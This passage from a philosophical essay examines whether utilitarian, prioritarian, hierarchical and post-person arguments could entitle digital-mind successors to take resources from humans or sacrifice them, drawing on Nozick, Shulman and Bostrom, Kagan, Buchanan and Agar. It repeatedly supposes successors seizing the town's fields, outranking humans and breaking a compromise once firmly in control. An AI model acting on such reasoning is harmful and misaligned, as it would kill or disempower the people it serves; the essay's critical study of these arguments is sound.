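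This successor is only twice as efficient as a human, far from a utility monster. Even if it gained only 11 per unit, taking everything would still produce the higher total, 1,100 compared with 1,090. The size of the gain doesn't change the verdict, so ten people die for an improvement of less than 1%, just as they would for one of 500%.

Maximising average welfare would not help the humans. The average is 173 if the successor does not take everything. If it does, the average rises to about 182 when the dead are counted at zero welfare, or to 2,000 when they are left out. Nozick similarly objects that average utilitarianism would let a person kill everyone else if doing so made the killer ecstatic.

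A limit on individual welfare would help the humans here. If no life could be worth more than 1,000, the successor would reach its limit after 50 units and lose nothing by leaving the humans their 10. But if a hundred successors each used 1 unit and had a life worth 20, none would come near the limit, and the totals would again be 2,000 and 1,900.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Many philosophers who like utilitarianism but dislike such results turn to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Chappell suspects that this idea explains much of why people find Nozick's example compelling, since the monster is already well off when it starts to eat everyone else.

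A simple way to give priority to the worse off is to take the square root of each individual's lifetime welfare before adding. Raising someone from 0 to 10 then adds about 3.2 to the sum, while raising someone from 1,800 to 1,810 adds only about 0.1. The table below applies this method to three versions of the example. In every version, total welfare is 2,000 if the successors take everything and 1,900 if they spare the humans.

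| Successors the 100 units can support | Priority-weighted sum if they take everything | Priority-weighted sum if they spare the ten humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1, gaining 20 per unit | 45 | 74 |
| 100, each using 1 unit for a life worth 20 | 447 | 434 |
| 1,000, each using a tenth of a unit for a life worth 2 | 1,414 | 1,304 |

Giving priority to the worse off easily protects the humans against a single successor but not against a hundred, however strong the priority is. With a hundred successors, the disputed 10 units can support either ten human lives worth 10 or ten successor lives worth 20. Anyone who goes without gets nothing, so neither group starts out worse off, and a prioritarian then prefers the larger benefit.

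The third version is even worse for the humans. Each successor's life is worth only a fifth of a human's, but the 10 units would support a hundred successors, and giving priority to the worse off favours spreading welfare thinly over many badly off beings. People often adopt this view to restrain aggregation, but here it makes the case against the humans stronger than it was with a hundred happier successors.

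These sums treat a successor that never exists the same as one that exists and gets nothing. Someone who thinks that merely possible beings have no claims would object, and whether new lives can make up for lost ones is a separate dispute. But the objection counts in the humans' favor only until the successors exist, because after that ten of the successors will die if the humans keep their units.

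Giving priority to the worst off would also disadvantage humans if the successors were miserable. Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, asks us to imagine Jane, whose life is so wretched that it is worth not living, and a "Priority Monster" that is just as wretched at every moment but lives far longer. The monster is much worse off than Jane over its whole life, so a strong enough priority for the worst off would require us to cure its mild headache instead of sparing Jane many years of misery. Pummer argues that prioritarians have no plausible way to avoid this conclusion and that utilitarians avoid it easily, because a headache is a smaller harm than years of misery. A miserable digital mind that ran very fast and could not die would resemble Pummer's monster.

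### Diminishing returns, rules and fear

Utilitarians often say they can protect the badly off without giving extra weight to their welfare. According to *The Equality Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, they care about equality largely because most goods have diminishing marginal utility, which means that the more of something a person has, the less they benefit from another unit of it. For example, ten thousand dollars will usually do more for a poor child than for a millionaire.

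If the successor's gains diminished in this way, the humans might keep their share. Suppose its first 90 units brought 20 each but its last 10 brought only 5 each. Taking everything would then yield 1,850, while sparing the humans would still yield 1,900.

But returns diminish only for an individual who is running out of good uses for a resource. As Pummer points out, some people who are already well off still benefit a lot from each extra dollar, while a disabled child's medical costs may be so high that $10,000 barely helps. Humans might be in the child's position, since keeping a human body alive takes a lot of resources. A successor could also avoid diminishing returns by copying itself, since resources that would do little for the original could do much more for a new copy that had none.

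Rule utilitarians offer a different protection. They think an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare. A rule against killing innocent people for their resources works very well among humans, who tend to exaggerate the benefits of what they already want to do. If they could make exceptions whenever they expected a gain, they would make far too many.

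It is less clear that this holds for successors. If they could predict consequences accurately and were not biased in their own favour, a rule that let them take the town's fields whenever the total gain was certain would produce more welfare than a rule that never let them. Rule utilitarianism would then lead to the same result as simple addition. Its defenders can reply that the successor would be judging its own case. The figures of 20 for itself and 10 for a human are estimates of welfare in two very different kinds of mind, and if it has overrated its own welfare by a factor of two, the gain disappears. This is a good reason for caution when the margin is 5%, but a weaker one when a unit could support a hundred digital minds that are functional duplicates of human minds, because then there is little doubt about how their welfare compares with ours.

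The other familiar reply is that if a society lets the strong sacrifice the weak, everyone who might one day be weak will live in fear. Nozick challenges this by asking whether utilitarians would forbid a painless murder in the night only because potential victims might worry, and how they would explain what those victims are worried about.

In the example, the sum already includes the ten deaths, so fear would have to remove another 100 points of welfare, as much as ten whole human lives contain, to cancel the gain. The ten humans are unlikely to suffer that much in advance, especially if the successor acts quickly, and afterwards there are no humans left to be afraid. Fear among the successors is more likely to cancel the gain. It would do so if a hundred of them each lost 1 point because they expected a later generation to treat them as they had treated the humans. Shulman and Bostrom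 think that economic pressure could lead to the frequent deletion of "obsolete" minds, so this fear would have some basis.

But successors could avoid this fear by adopting a firm rule that protected successors but not humans, or by redesigning themselves so that the prospect of deletion no longer bothered them. Either change would remove the utilitarian's reason for restraint without making humans any safer.

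### Putting suffering first

Negative utilitarians think reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and strict ones think only reducing suffering matters. (Nozick uses the same name for a different view, that nobody may sacrifice an animal unless the benefits exceed the loss.) A strict negative utilitarian would give no weight to the successor's extra pleasures, so if the successor is not suffering, its 20 points per unit provide no reason to take anything from anyone.

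A strict negative utilitarian would have a reason to kill the ten humans even if nobody wanted their resources, because every human life contains some suffering and a painless death would prevent whatever suffering was still to come. The view forbids starving the town, but it seems to recommend gassing its residents in their sleep, unless the deaths would cause more suffering elsewhere. Milder versions give suffering extra weight but still count happiness. They avoid this result because the good in a life can outweigh the bad, but they must then count the successor's pleasures too.

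The view would also favour a successor in agony. Chappell imagines a "Negative Utility Monster", an unkillable being that suffers immensely at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. If nobody owns the resource yet, Chappell thinks it very plausible that the being should get it. If humans already hold the resource and would die without it, he finds giving it to the being much less obviously right but still defensible. He suspects that our resistance comes from an unfair preference for whoever has things now.

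This example is uncomfortable for anyone who wants an absolute minimum for humans, because it is harder to refuse the town's fields to minds in torment with no other source of relief than to happy minds that would like to be happier. About a fifth of the respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey expected the welfare of digital minds to be negative overall, because people might neglect or exploit them or because training might be painful. A human society that built suffering minds would create the strongest utilitarian claims against itself.

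### If the successor is unsure

Suppose a successor is 90% confident that utilitarianism is right and only total welfare matters, but gives a 10% chance to the view that killing people for their resources is seriously wrong. One way to decide is to weight the value of each action under each view by the probability that the view is true. Taking everything gains 100 points if utilitarianism is true, so the expected gain is 90. By this method, the successor should spare the ten humans if killing them would be more than 900 points worse than sparing them under the rival view, or more than 90 points per killing. A human life in the example is worth 10 points, so each killing would have to be more than nine times as bad as the loss of welfare involved. Many people who believe in rights would say killing is that bad.

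The method needs a common scale for welfare and the wrongness of killing, and nobody knows how to construct one. It also protects humans least when the successor has most to gain. If taking everything added a million points instead of 100, the killings would have to be 9 million points worse than sparing the humans for the method to rule them out.

Shulman and Bostrom, citing the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, note that uncertainty can even work against us. Under some methods of handling uncertainty, someone who thinks it unlikely that super-beneficiaries should get all resources might still have to give them everything, because so much would be at stake if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that uncertainty supports setting aside at least some resources for existing humans, even for someone who thinks spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably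 be better.

### Leaving humans a small share

Once super-beneficiaries exist, Shulman and Bostrom say, a simple utilitarian view implies that humans should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful. They do not recommend this. They compare three policies:

- Policy A gives 100% of resources to humans.
- Policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

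A utilitarian who cares about total welfare would consider C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C may be more than 90% as good as A for ordinary humans, because an economy of digital minds could be so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed everything humans own today. If nobody knows yet which side will control the future, or which moral theory is right, both sides have good reason to give up a small chance of getting everything for a much better chance of C.

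The wealthier the successor, the smaller the share of the total it gives up by sparing humans. In the 100-unit example, sparing the ten humans lowers the total by 100 points, or about 5%. With 100,000 units, the loss is still 100 points, but the total is 2 million, so the loss is 0.005%. A successor would not need much doubt about utilitarianism, or much fondness for humans, to accept that.

Such a compromise can be acceptable under most moral theories, though for different reasons. A prioritarian would be glad that the humans were not left with nothing, and someone who cares mainly about existing people would see them flourish. Negative utilitarians would want limits on the creation of miserable minds, which Shulman and Bostrom include in their proposal. Believers in rights would first ask who owned the resources. They would object if the humans left with 0.01% had previously held far more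 and had not agreed to give it up, but few of them think that humans own the distant galaxies.

The compromise is easier still because a utilitarian of this kind does not care where or when welfare occurs, as Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. The super-beneficiaries could therefore have most of their share in faraway galaxies and leave the Earth alone. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest three minimum levels for humanity, which they think are progressively harder to justify: a "fantastically good life" for everybody, a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, and human control of perhaps 10% of the total. For eight billion people, the second would come to 0.0008% of accessible resources, well under the share in policy C. The third would be a much larger concession, since a utilitarian would give up nearly a tenth of all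 possible value.

Keeping the compromise is harder than agreeing to it. A strict utilitarian still considers B slightly better than C and accepts C only as insurance or as part of a bargain. Once the successors are firmly in control, they no longer need the insurance, and the humans have nothing left to bargain with. Taking the last 0.01% would then increase the total, just as taking the last 10 units did.

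Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it would be fair to hold the successors to such an arrangement, and suggest considering a comparable case with humans. If people could make babies every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made, since no welfare system could support them all. Governments could therefore put similar limits on copying digital minds without treating those minds as inferior. They add that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

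A share of the total is still not a treatment floor. If there are only 100 units, Policy C would give the ten humans 0.01% of them, or a hundredth of a unit, which is a thousandth of the 10 units they need to live. A good life for everybody, the first of Bostrom and Shulman's minimum levels, is a treatment floor because it depends on what people need, not on how much there is to divide. A utilitarian can agree to it when resources are abundant. When they are scarce, as they are for the town, it would mean giving up a great deal of welfare, and a utilitarian would have to be very unsure of utilitarianism to accept that.

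## Does a more complex mind count for more?

A utilitarian successor could take the town's fields without thinking itself superior to anyone. But many people do think that superior minds matter more, at least when the superior minds are human. They would save a drowning child before a drowning mouse, probably because of what the child can think and feel. The view Chalmers reports, that the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, extends this reasoning to minds superior to ours.

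"Counting for more" can mean at least three things. A complex mind may have more welfare to gain or lose. Its life may contain better things than a simpler being's life can. Or, on the hierarchy view, it may have a higher moral status, so that its interests weigh more than the equal interests of a simpler being.

Suppose a human and a mouse have equally bad toothaches. Someone who believes only in greater welfare has no reason to treat the human first, because the pain is the same. Someone who believes only that human lives contain better things has no reason either, unless the toothache keeps the human from them. But on the hierarchy view, the human's pain matters more because of the kind of mind that feels it.

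### Greater welfare and better goods

Complexity is only a rough guide to welfare. Lit Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle?* warns against assuming that an animal that lives ten times as long has ten times as much welfare, since some brains run faster than others and might fit more experience into the same time. Neuron count is also an imperfect guide. A successor with a billion times our processing power might use nearly all of it to forecast the weather and feel no more than we do.

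John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous follower, made the best-known claim about better goods. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He considered one pleasure higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any amount of the other. He expected these people to prefer the pleasures of the intellect, and concluded that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig.

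If a successor had pleasures that were higher than ours in this sense, humans would fare worse under Mill's test than under ordinary utilitarianism. A utilitarian who only adds up amounts of pleasure must admit that enough human happiness outweighs any given pleasure of a successor, but someone who applied Mill's test strictly might deny that any amount of human happiness could outweigh one of these higher pleasures.

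It isn't clear, though, who could carry out the test. A posthuman who remembered being an ordinary human might say that it preferred an hour of its mathematics to all our music, and we could not contradict it from experience. But it might have lost the ability to enjoy our music, as adults lose the ability to enjoy peekaboo. An AI designed from scratch would never have had our pleasures, so it could not compare them with its own any better than we could.

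Perfectionists think that a good life consists in developing valuable capacities to a high degree, whether or not this is pleasant. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways digital minds might outdo us by this standard. Such minds could start life with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong, while every human adult has done some wrong. They could have more and deeper friendships, and keep them for far longer. And if the best achievements require the most intricate plans, digital minds could be "super-achievers" whose motivation and attention never flagged.

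Another tradition, going back to Aristotle, holds that a being flourishes by realising its own nature. An otter or a human could therefore flourish fully without a successor's abilities. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could flourish in this sense at least as well as a human, but they find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

These claims affect estimates of how much a successor would gain from the town's energy. For example, someone who thought a successor's achievements were very valuable could put its gain in the 100-unit example at 20 per unit, even if the successor felt little pleasure. None of the claims makes a human's hunger matter less than an equal hunger in a successor.

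### Kagan's case for hierarchy

The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the stronger claim that equal interests can count unequally. *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* summarises the argument of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He opposes unitarianism, the view that all beings with moral standing have the same moral status. Singer is a unitarian, and so is anyone who thinks people and fish have exactly the same right not to be killed.

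Kagan's central argument is that the features giving a being moral standing come in degrees, and that beings with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. He concludes that people have a higher status than dogs, and dogs a higher status than fish.

Kagan also argues that unitarianism has absurd results. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) describe what he considers his main example in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*. Suppose we should give priority to the worse off, and a typical mouse has much less welfare than a typical human. If mice have the same status as people, they are among the worst-off members of the moral community, and humans would have to spend almost all their effort on improving the lives of animals. Kagan thinks this is far too much to ask, and that we can avoid this conclusion by giving animals a lower status. Brouwer and van der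 Deijl deny that unitarianism is too demanding.

If the same argument is applied to a successor, humans become the badly off creatures whose claims could take up all its time, and giving humans a lower status would relieve it of that burden. In the 100-unit example, giving priority to the worse off protected ten humans from a single successor that gained 20 per unit. If we multiply the successor's priority-weighted welfare by 14 to reflect its higher status, humans lose that protection, because it becomes slightly better for the successor to take everything.

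Kagan relies heavily on judgments about simple cases. He asks whether it would be better to help a person or an animal if both had the same amount of welfare at stake, and is inclined to help the person. Such judgments are weak evidence, since everyone who makes them belongs to the favoured group. A successor's judgment that it should be helped before a human would be weak evidence for the same reason.

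It also matters which features determine status. Kagan's candidates include the capacity for welfare and the capacity for agency, which he defines broadly as having preferences and acting on them. He thinks agency is enough for moral standing even without feeling, so turning off HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, forever would wrong it. On his view, a successor could outrank us without ever having felt anything. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that a thermostat would also qualify as an agent, since it "wants" a certain temperature and acts to bring it about. Kagan told them he could require more complex ways of representing the world, but they doubt anyone can draw a principled line.

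### Beings superior to us

Kagan accepts that his view allows for beings with a higher status than ours. He calls this possibility "humbling" but does not think it unacceptable. In the book, he adds that superior beings would still have strong duties to us. Even Brouwer and van der Deijl, who reject his view, think he convincingly answers the worry that such beings could enslave us.

Kagan thinks animals count for less than people, but he still calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". By the same reasoning, a successor that ranked us with cattle would not be entitled to treat us as we treat cattle. But Kagan says we are far from having a detailed hierarchical theory, so he cannot say exactly what higher beings would owe lower ones.

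Kagan is more troubled by another implication, that ordinary adults should differ slightly in status because they differ in mental capacities. His solution is practical realism, the idea that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual limits of knowledge and motivation. Because humans could not reliably sort creatures into a hundred grades, he expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary human adults on the same level. He calls this a limited hierarchy. As an illustration, he suggests five levels for animals, with great apes and dolphins at the top and insects at the bottom.

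This makes humans equal to one another but not to a successor. Kagan says we might need to add a few levels if we ever met superior beings. His solution also depends on how bad we are at judging minds, and he concedes that better judges could use more levels. A successor that could scan every human brain might be able to use thousands of levels. It could then rank the brilliant mathematician above her less gifted brother, which Kagan hoped to avoid.

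Another of Kagan's ideas might help humans a little. He thinks that people with severe cognitive impairments have a higher status than animals with similar minds, because they could have been persons. By the same reasoning, an unenhanced human who could have been enhanced might deserve a higher status than their present mind would give them. But the more easily a successor could enhance other animals, the more of them would get the same increase.

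### Super-patients

Shulman and Bostrom use Kagan's view to explain what they mean by a super-patient, a being whose welfare counts for more than a human's. Unlike a super-beneficiary, a super-patient may get less welfare than a human from the same resource.

The difference can determine who gets the energy. Suppose the single successor in the 100-unit example gains only 8 per unit, making it less efficient than the ten humans, who each turn 1 unit into a life worth 10.

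| Weight of the successor's welfare | Total if it takes everything | Total if it spares the ten humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal status) | 800 | 720 + 100 = 820 |
| 3 (higher status) | 2,400 | 2,160 + 100 = 2,260 |

The disputed 10 units of energy would add 100 to the humans' welfare or 80 to the successor's. If both have equal status, sparing the humans is better by 20. If the successor's welfare has a weight of 3, taking everything is better by 140, although nobody's welfare has changed. Any weight above 1.25 makes taking everything the better option. If the weight were above 10, the successor could claim the energy even if it gained only 1 per unit.

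People could at least try to estimate how much welfare a successor gets from a unit of energy. It is much harder to see what would count as evidence that its status is 3 rather than 1.2, and Kagan offers no method for finding such a number. If a successor has a higher status because of its capacity for welfare, we may also count that capacity twice, first in its gain per unit and again in the weight we give that gain.

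Super-patients might also take few resources to build. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human brain has little to do with moral status. A large part of it processes detailed images, yet blind people have the same status as people with perfect sight. Engineers who left out such parts could support more minds of human status, or minds of higher status, with the same resources.

Shulman and Bostrom rest their main argument on super-beneficiaries instead, because many philosophers deny that any status could be higher than a human's.

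### From ranking animals to being ranked

Many people cannot easily dismiss super-patients, because they already rank animals below humans on similar grounds. The argument against them runs:

1. Humans may sacrifice animals for human benefit because human mental capacities are much higher.
2. A successor's mental capacities would be at least as far above ours.
3. So a successor may sacrifice humans for its own benefit.

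Anyone who accepts the first premise must either accept the conclusion or find a relevant difference between the two cases, but the argument does not prove that a successor may sacrifice humans.

*Anarchy, State and Utopia* contains an early version of this challenge. Nozick imagines a scale with three moral statuses. A being with status 1 may not be sacrificed for anyone else. A being with status 2 may be sacrificed only for beings higher on the scale. A being with status 3 may be sacrificed for beings at its own level or above. People usually assume that animals have status 3 and humans have status 1, but Nozick writes, "Perhaps we occupy status 2!" Our experience cannot rule this out, because the rule against sacrificing people has only ever been applied to sacrifices for other people, which both statuses forbid.

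In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He supposes that someone may kill one innocent person if nothing else would save about a thousand others. He finds it plausible that, if supra-persons also had greater welfare and longer lives, someone may kill one human to save perhaps 900 or 950 of them. Killing one supra-person might also be justified only by saving more than a thousand humans.

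These numbers are surprisingly favorable to us. McMahan notes that most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a single human. A supra-person who treated us the same way would think it permissible to kill one of us to save a single patient, rather than requiring 900. So even if a successor ranks higher, we need a further argument to determine how much more it may do to us.

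### What it costs to avoid the ranking

One response is to reject the ranking of animals and accept unitarianism. The successor would then have no higher status than humans, but most people would have to change how they live. McMahan says that Americans kill billions of animals a year for what he considers a trivial difference in pleasure between meals with and without meat. Kagan thinks unitarians who believe in rights would also have to forbid a starving person to kill a fish. Even with equal status, a successor with more welfare at stake would still take priority, so humans might give up meat and still lose the town's fields to it.

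A second response is that full moral status requires only reaching a certain threshold, which humans have already reached. In the blog post *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains the appeal of this view. We do not think that people deserve more consideration because they feel more joy and suffering in everyday life, or because they are more rational or creative. This suggests that a superhuman being would be our moral equal, not our superior.

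Defenders of a threshold have to explain why it lies just below us. Kagan considers a version on which status stops rising at the human level and perhaps starts rising again above it, but he finds it hard to see what would be special about the range of capacities that normal humans happen to have. Schwitzgebel mentions in his post two ways superhuman beings might still take priority over us. They might have so much more of a capacity that it became a difference in kind, or so much at stake that their interests usually outweighed ours despite their equal status.

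A third response is that humans outrank animals because they are human, not because they are clever. McMahan thinks few people really believe this, since many accept abortion or the use of human embryos in research. Supra-persons might also form a species of their own, which could then have a higher status than ours. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines AI friends and relatives who do not differ from us in any psychological or social respect that matters, and calls it "noxious bigotry" to put them outside our central circle of concern because of their species.

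The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in his essay "The Human Prejudice" that being human is a morally relevant fact about us. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) defends him against transhumanist critics. His argument may well justify humans in siding with humans, but it would give a non-human successor no reason to do so. If the successor may favour its own kind as we favour ours, the argument would support its claim to the fields as much as the town's.

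Appeals to relationships have the same weakness. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states give more generous welfare payments to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and just as deserving. Humans could cite this practice to favour one another over digital minds, but once the successors governed, they might cite it to favour one another over humans. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar claims of special privilege to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

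Religious believers may reject the idea of ranking minds. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post argued that human dignity comes from a creative act, as in the Christian idea that humans are made in God's image, and that nobody can grade dignity that is given. This view would protect a person with dementia as much as a genius. It would not persuade a successor without the same beliefs, and believers would have to decide whether a being made by humans could also have that dignity.

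### Unknown capacities and uncertain numbers

Schwitzgebel also considers whether a successor could have superhuman standing through a capacity that we lack altogether, rather than through more of what we have. We might be unable to imagine this capacity, just as a sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency. Perhaps sea turtles matter because they can feel, and humans matter more because they can also follow moral norms. Beings with some further property might then matter more still. Someone who thinks that only one thing gives moral standing, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain, can reject this. But people who think that several things give moral standing have no obvious reason to believe that humans have them all.

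We would struggle to evaluate a successor's claim to such a capacity. Nozick imagines visitors who go through every stage of moral development that human psychologists have identified, and then fourteen more. They tell us that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their well-being, but that we are too primitive to understand why. They might be right, but cynical visitors who simply wanted our planet could tell us the same thing, and we could not tell the two groups apart by their arguments.

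Even the capacities we know might occur separately in a successor. Schwitzgebel observes that on Earth, humans seem to have the richest pleasures, the greatest rationality and the most impressive achievements of any animal, so nobody has had to decide which matters most. But engineers might build a brilliant mind with no emotions, or a planet-sized machine that felt the equivalent of 10<sup>30</sup> human orgasms every second but could not think. Depending on the theory, such a being could be our superior, our equal or not a person. Complexity would not settle which of the two counts for more, since each exceeds the other in some capacity.

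The remaining difficulty is how to count persons, which matters even to people who think all persons are equal. Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster", a being with a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it splits into a thousand copies that do separate tasks, and on Wednesday they merge into one individual who remembers everything they did. On Thursday it splits into a thousand again, and this time 200 go on to lead separate lives.

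If each copy gets a vote and a full share of resources, the monster can win any election and take most of the wealth by dividing at the right moment. If all the copies have to divide one share, those that want to live independently must either be poor or merge again, and merging might be like dying. Schwitzgebel suggests that we might give the monster a partly superhuman standing, counting it as one person for some purposes and giving it more weight for others. He also imagines a huge entity, about as capable as several humans, whose parts overlap so much that it is neither clearly one mind nor clearly many.

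The number of successors would not matter to a utilitarian who only adds up welfare. But when the gain was 20 per unit, giving priority to the worse off protected the ten humans from one successor but not from a hundred. A successor that could divide into a hundred copies before the energy was shared out, and merge again afterwards, might count as one or as a hundred. Without a rule for counting it, we could not say whether the humans should keep their 10 units.

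## Does being a person protect us from being outranked?

Opponents of human enhancement have long feared that posthumans would treat ordinary people as inferiors. Fukuyama worries that they might enslave us. In 2002 the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for a treaty against inheritable genetic modification, partly because they expected a posthuman species to regard everyone else as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter.

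Bostrom answered such fears in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He pointed out that people in modern societies already differ greatly in abilities such as strength and intelligence, and that these differences do not lead to massacres. He also expected enhancement to produce a continuum of modified people, not two hostile species. He saw no reason why recognising the dignity of posthumans should diminish that of humans. The comparison with existing societies is only mildly reassuring, since the cleverest human is much closer to the average human than a successor would be.

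Bostrom was partly predicting how posthumans would behave. But the fear is also a moral one, which would remain even if posthumans behaved well. If they had a higher moral status than we do, they might be entitled to do things to us that we may not do to one another.

### Buchanan's threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan began the debate about whether a being could have a higher moral status than a person with *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). Philosophers now call such a being a post-person, and Buchanan doubts that any could exist.

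For Buchanan, a person is a being that can give reasons for its actions and respond to the reasons of others, so that each can hold the other to account. He treats this capacity as a threshold. Some people reason much better than others, but nobody thinks this entitles a judge to do more to a gullible neighbour than the neighbour may do to the judge. Buchanan's moral equality assumption is that all persons have the same moral status. If technology greatly improved someone's reasoning, he would expect them to be "an enhanced person", with the same status as before.

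Buchanan has two further reasons to doubt that there is a threshold of moral status above personhood. First, persons are already inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one of them merely because others would gain more, and it is hard to see how a being's status could improve on that. Second, nobody has described the higher threshold. He warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone says what the threshold would be.

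In Buchanan's view, ordinary persons would keep their rights even if post-persons arrived. They have these rights because they can reason and answer for themselves, and they would still be able to do so even if a successor could do it better.

Buchanan worries more that posthumans might have the same status as us but different rights. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, recounts Buchanan's analogy with card games. People who want to play bridge may leave out those who can only manage Go Fish, and enhanced people might similarly set up an economy and a political system too complicated for the rest of us. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, compares this to the way adults bar children from voting and run democracies that some people with cognitive disabilities cannot understand.

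So the people of the town could lose their votes while remaining the successor's equals. That would not entitle anyone to starve them, since children cannot vote but still have a right to food. But people with no say in decisions about their land have little power to keep it.

### Could there be a second threshold?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, accepts that personhood is a threshold but thinks there is probably another one above it. He borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong thresholds, above which no improvement changes a being's status, and weak thresholds, above which moderate improvements don't change it but very large ones might. Agar illustrates a weak threshold with a language school that has introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, and learning ten more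 words won't move most of them up, but enough study will.

Animals illustrate the same point. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) describes genetically modified mice with better memories and lifespans up to 65% longer than normal. Few people would think these mice have a higher moral status than ordinary ones, but more would think so of a mouse that could argue about its treatment. Every person we have met falls within the range of moderate differences, so we can't infer from human equality whether personhood is a strong threshold or a weak one.

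Agar follows McMahan on inviolability, and McMahan's numbers for supra-persons imply that it comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant if that were the only way to stop the reactor from destroying a town, but sacrificing a post-person might require a stronger justification.

Agar has an ingenious explanation of why nobody can describe the higher threshold. If it consists of a way of reasoning, then anyone who really understood it could do some of that reasoning, however badly, and would already be a post-person. Similarly, someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. So we should expect to be unable to say what we lack. But we would be just as unable to describe a higher status if there were fifty of them or none, so Agar needs positive evidence that one exists.

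Agar argues by induction from the three moral statuses we already know: that of rocks, which is zero, that of sentient animals such as sheep, and that of persons. Practical reasoning could improve without limit beyond the human level, and Agar thinks this vast range probably includes a higher status. He considers his argument stronger than the one behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because that extrapolates from a single inhabited planet and his starts from three cases.

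Agar's series of rocks, sheep and persons is weaker evidence for a status above persons than it seems. Rocks have no moral standing, so the series contains only two statuses, and Singer and other unitarians deny that sheep and persons differ in status. Each step in the series also added a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then reasoning, while most descriptions of posthumans give them more of the capacities we already have. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller also replied to Agar that we have too little reason to expect enhanced humans to have a higher status than unenhanced ones.

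Agar adds that we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But mathematicians have nothing to gain from that equation, whereas a successor that claimed a higher status would be judging in its own favour. Its sincerity would not rule out bias, since plenty of slaveholders sincerely believed that they were superior to the people they enslaved.

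### Emergencies and opportunities

Suppose Agar is right that post-persons are possible. He assumes they would never do anything to us that morality forbids, but he still thinks we would have a lot to fear, because morality would forbid them less than it forbids us.

The nuclear plant is what McMahan calls a supreme emergency, in which sacrificing a few prevents a disaster for many. Such emergencies are rare, and people might put up with being the first candidates for sacrifice if post-persons also brought them prosperity and scientific progress. Agar is more worried about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice secures a great benefit, because these are common. Humans eat animals for their taste and nutrition, and perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might have diseases too, and if they had descended from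 us, we would be ideal subjects for their experiments.

If the digital minds want the town's fields so that they can make more minds, their situation looks more like an opportunity than an emergency, because nobody will die if they don't get the fields. A rule that allowed sacrifices only in emergencies would protect the town, but one that also allowed them for large benefits probably would not.

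At present, nobody may kill a person in an experiment, however useful the results would be to other people. Agar considers two explanations. The first is that people have a property, such as practical reason, that rules this out, and we would keep that property after post-persons arrived. The second is that people have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true once post-persons were involved. He prefers the second because we already feed carrots to rabbits and sacrifice monkeys for people, so beings of higher status generally seem entitled to benefit at the expense of those below them.

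But his explanation gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose a fungus is killing a species of wild frog, and a vet can develop a cure only by infecting a few frogs and letting them die. No human will benefit. On his account, the frogs should be off limits, just as humans are now, because they have the highest status of any beings with something at stake. But most people who accept animal experiments would surely accept this one. (Agar could not reply that this is an emergency, because he counts medical research as an opportunity.) This suggests that something about humans, perhaps that they can refuse, protects them from such experiments, and not their place at the top.

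Agar also doubts that we would get much in return for our sacrifices. Researchers have used monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would give a monkey an expensive new therapy while human patients were still waiting. He mentions Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all its matter and energy into material for thought, and notes that this could include human brains and bodies.

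### Is that a reason not to create them?

Agar concludes that we should not risk creating post-persons. He calls them "especially morally needy beings", whose needs would take precedence over ours once they existed. Since nobody is obliged to create them, we can avoid having to meet those needs.

Douglas suggests that other people's enhancements might increase the range of circumstances in which it is permissible to harm those who remain unenhanced. He calls this a "metaharm." Someone could suffer it without anyone ever acting on that permission, just as a tenant is worse off if her landlord gains the right to evict her, even if he never uses it.

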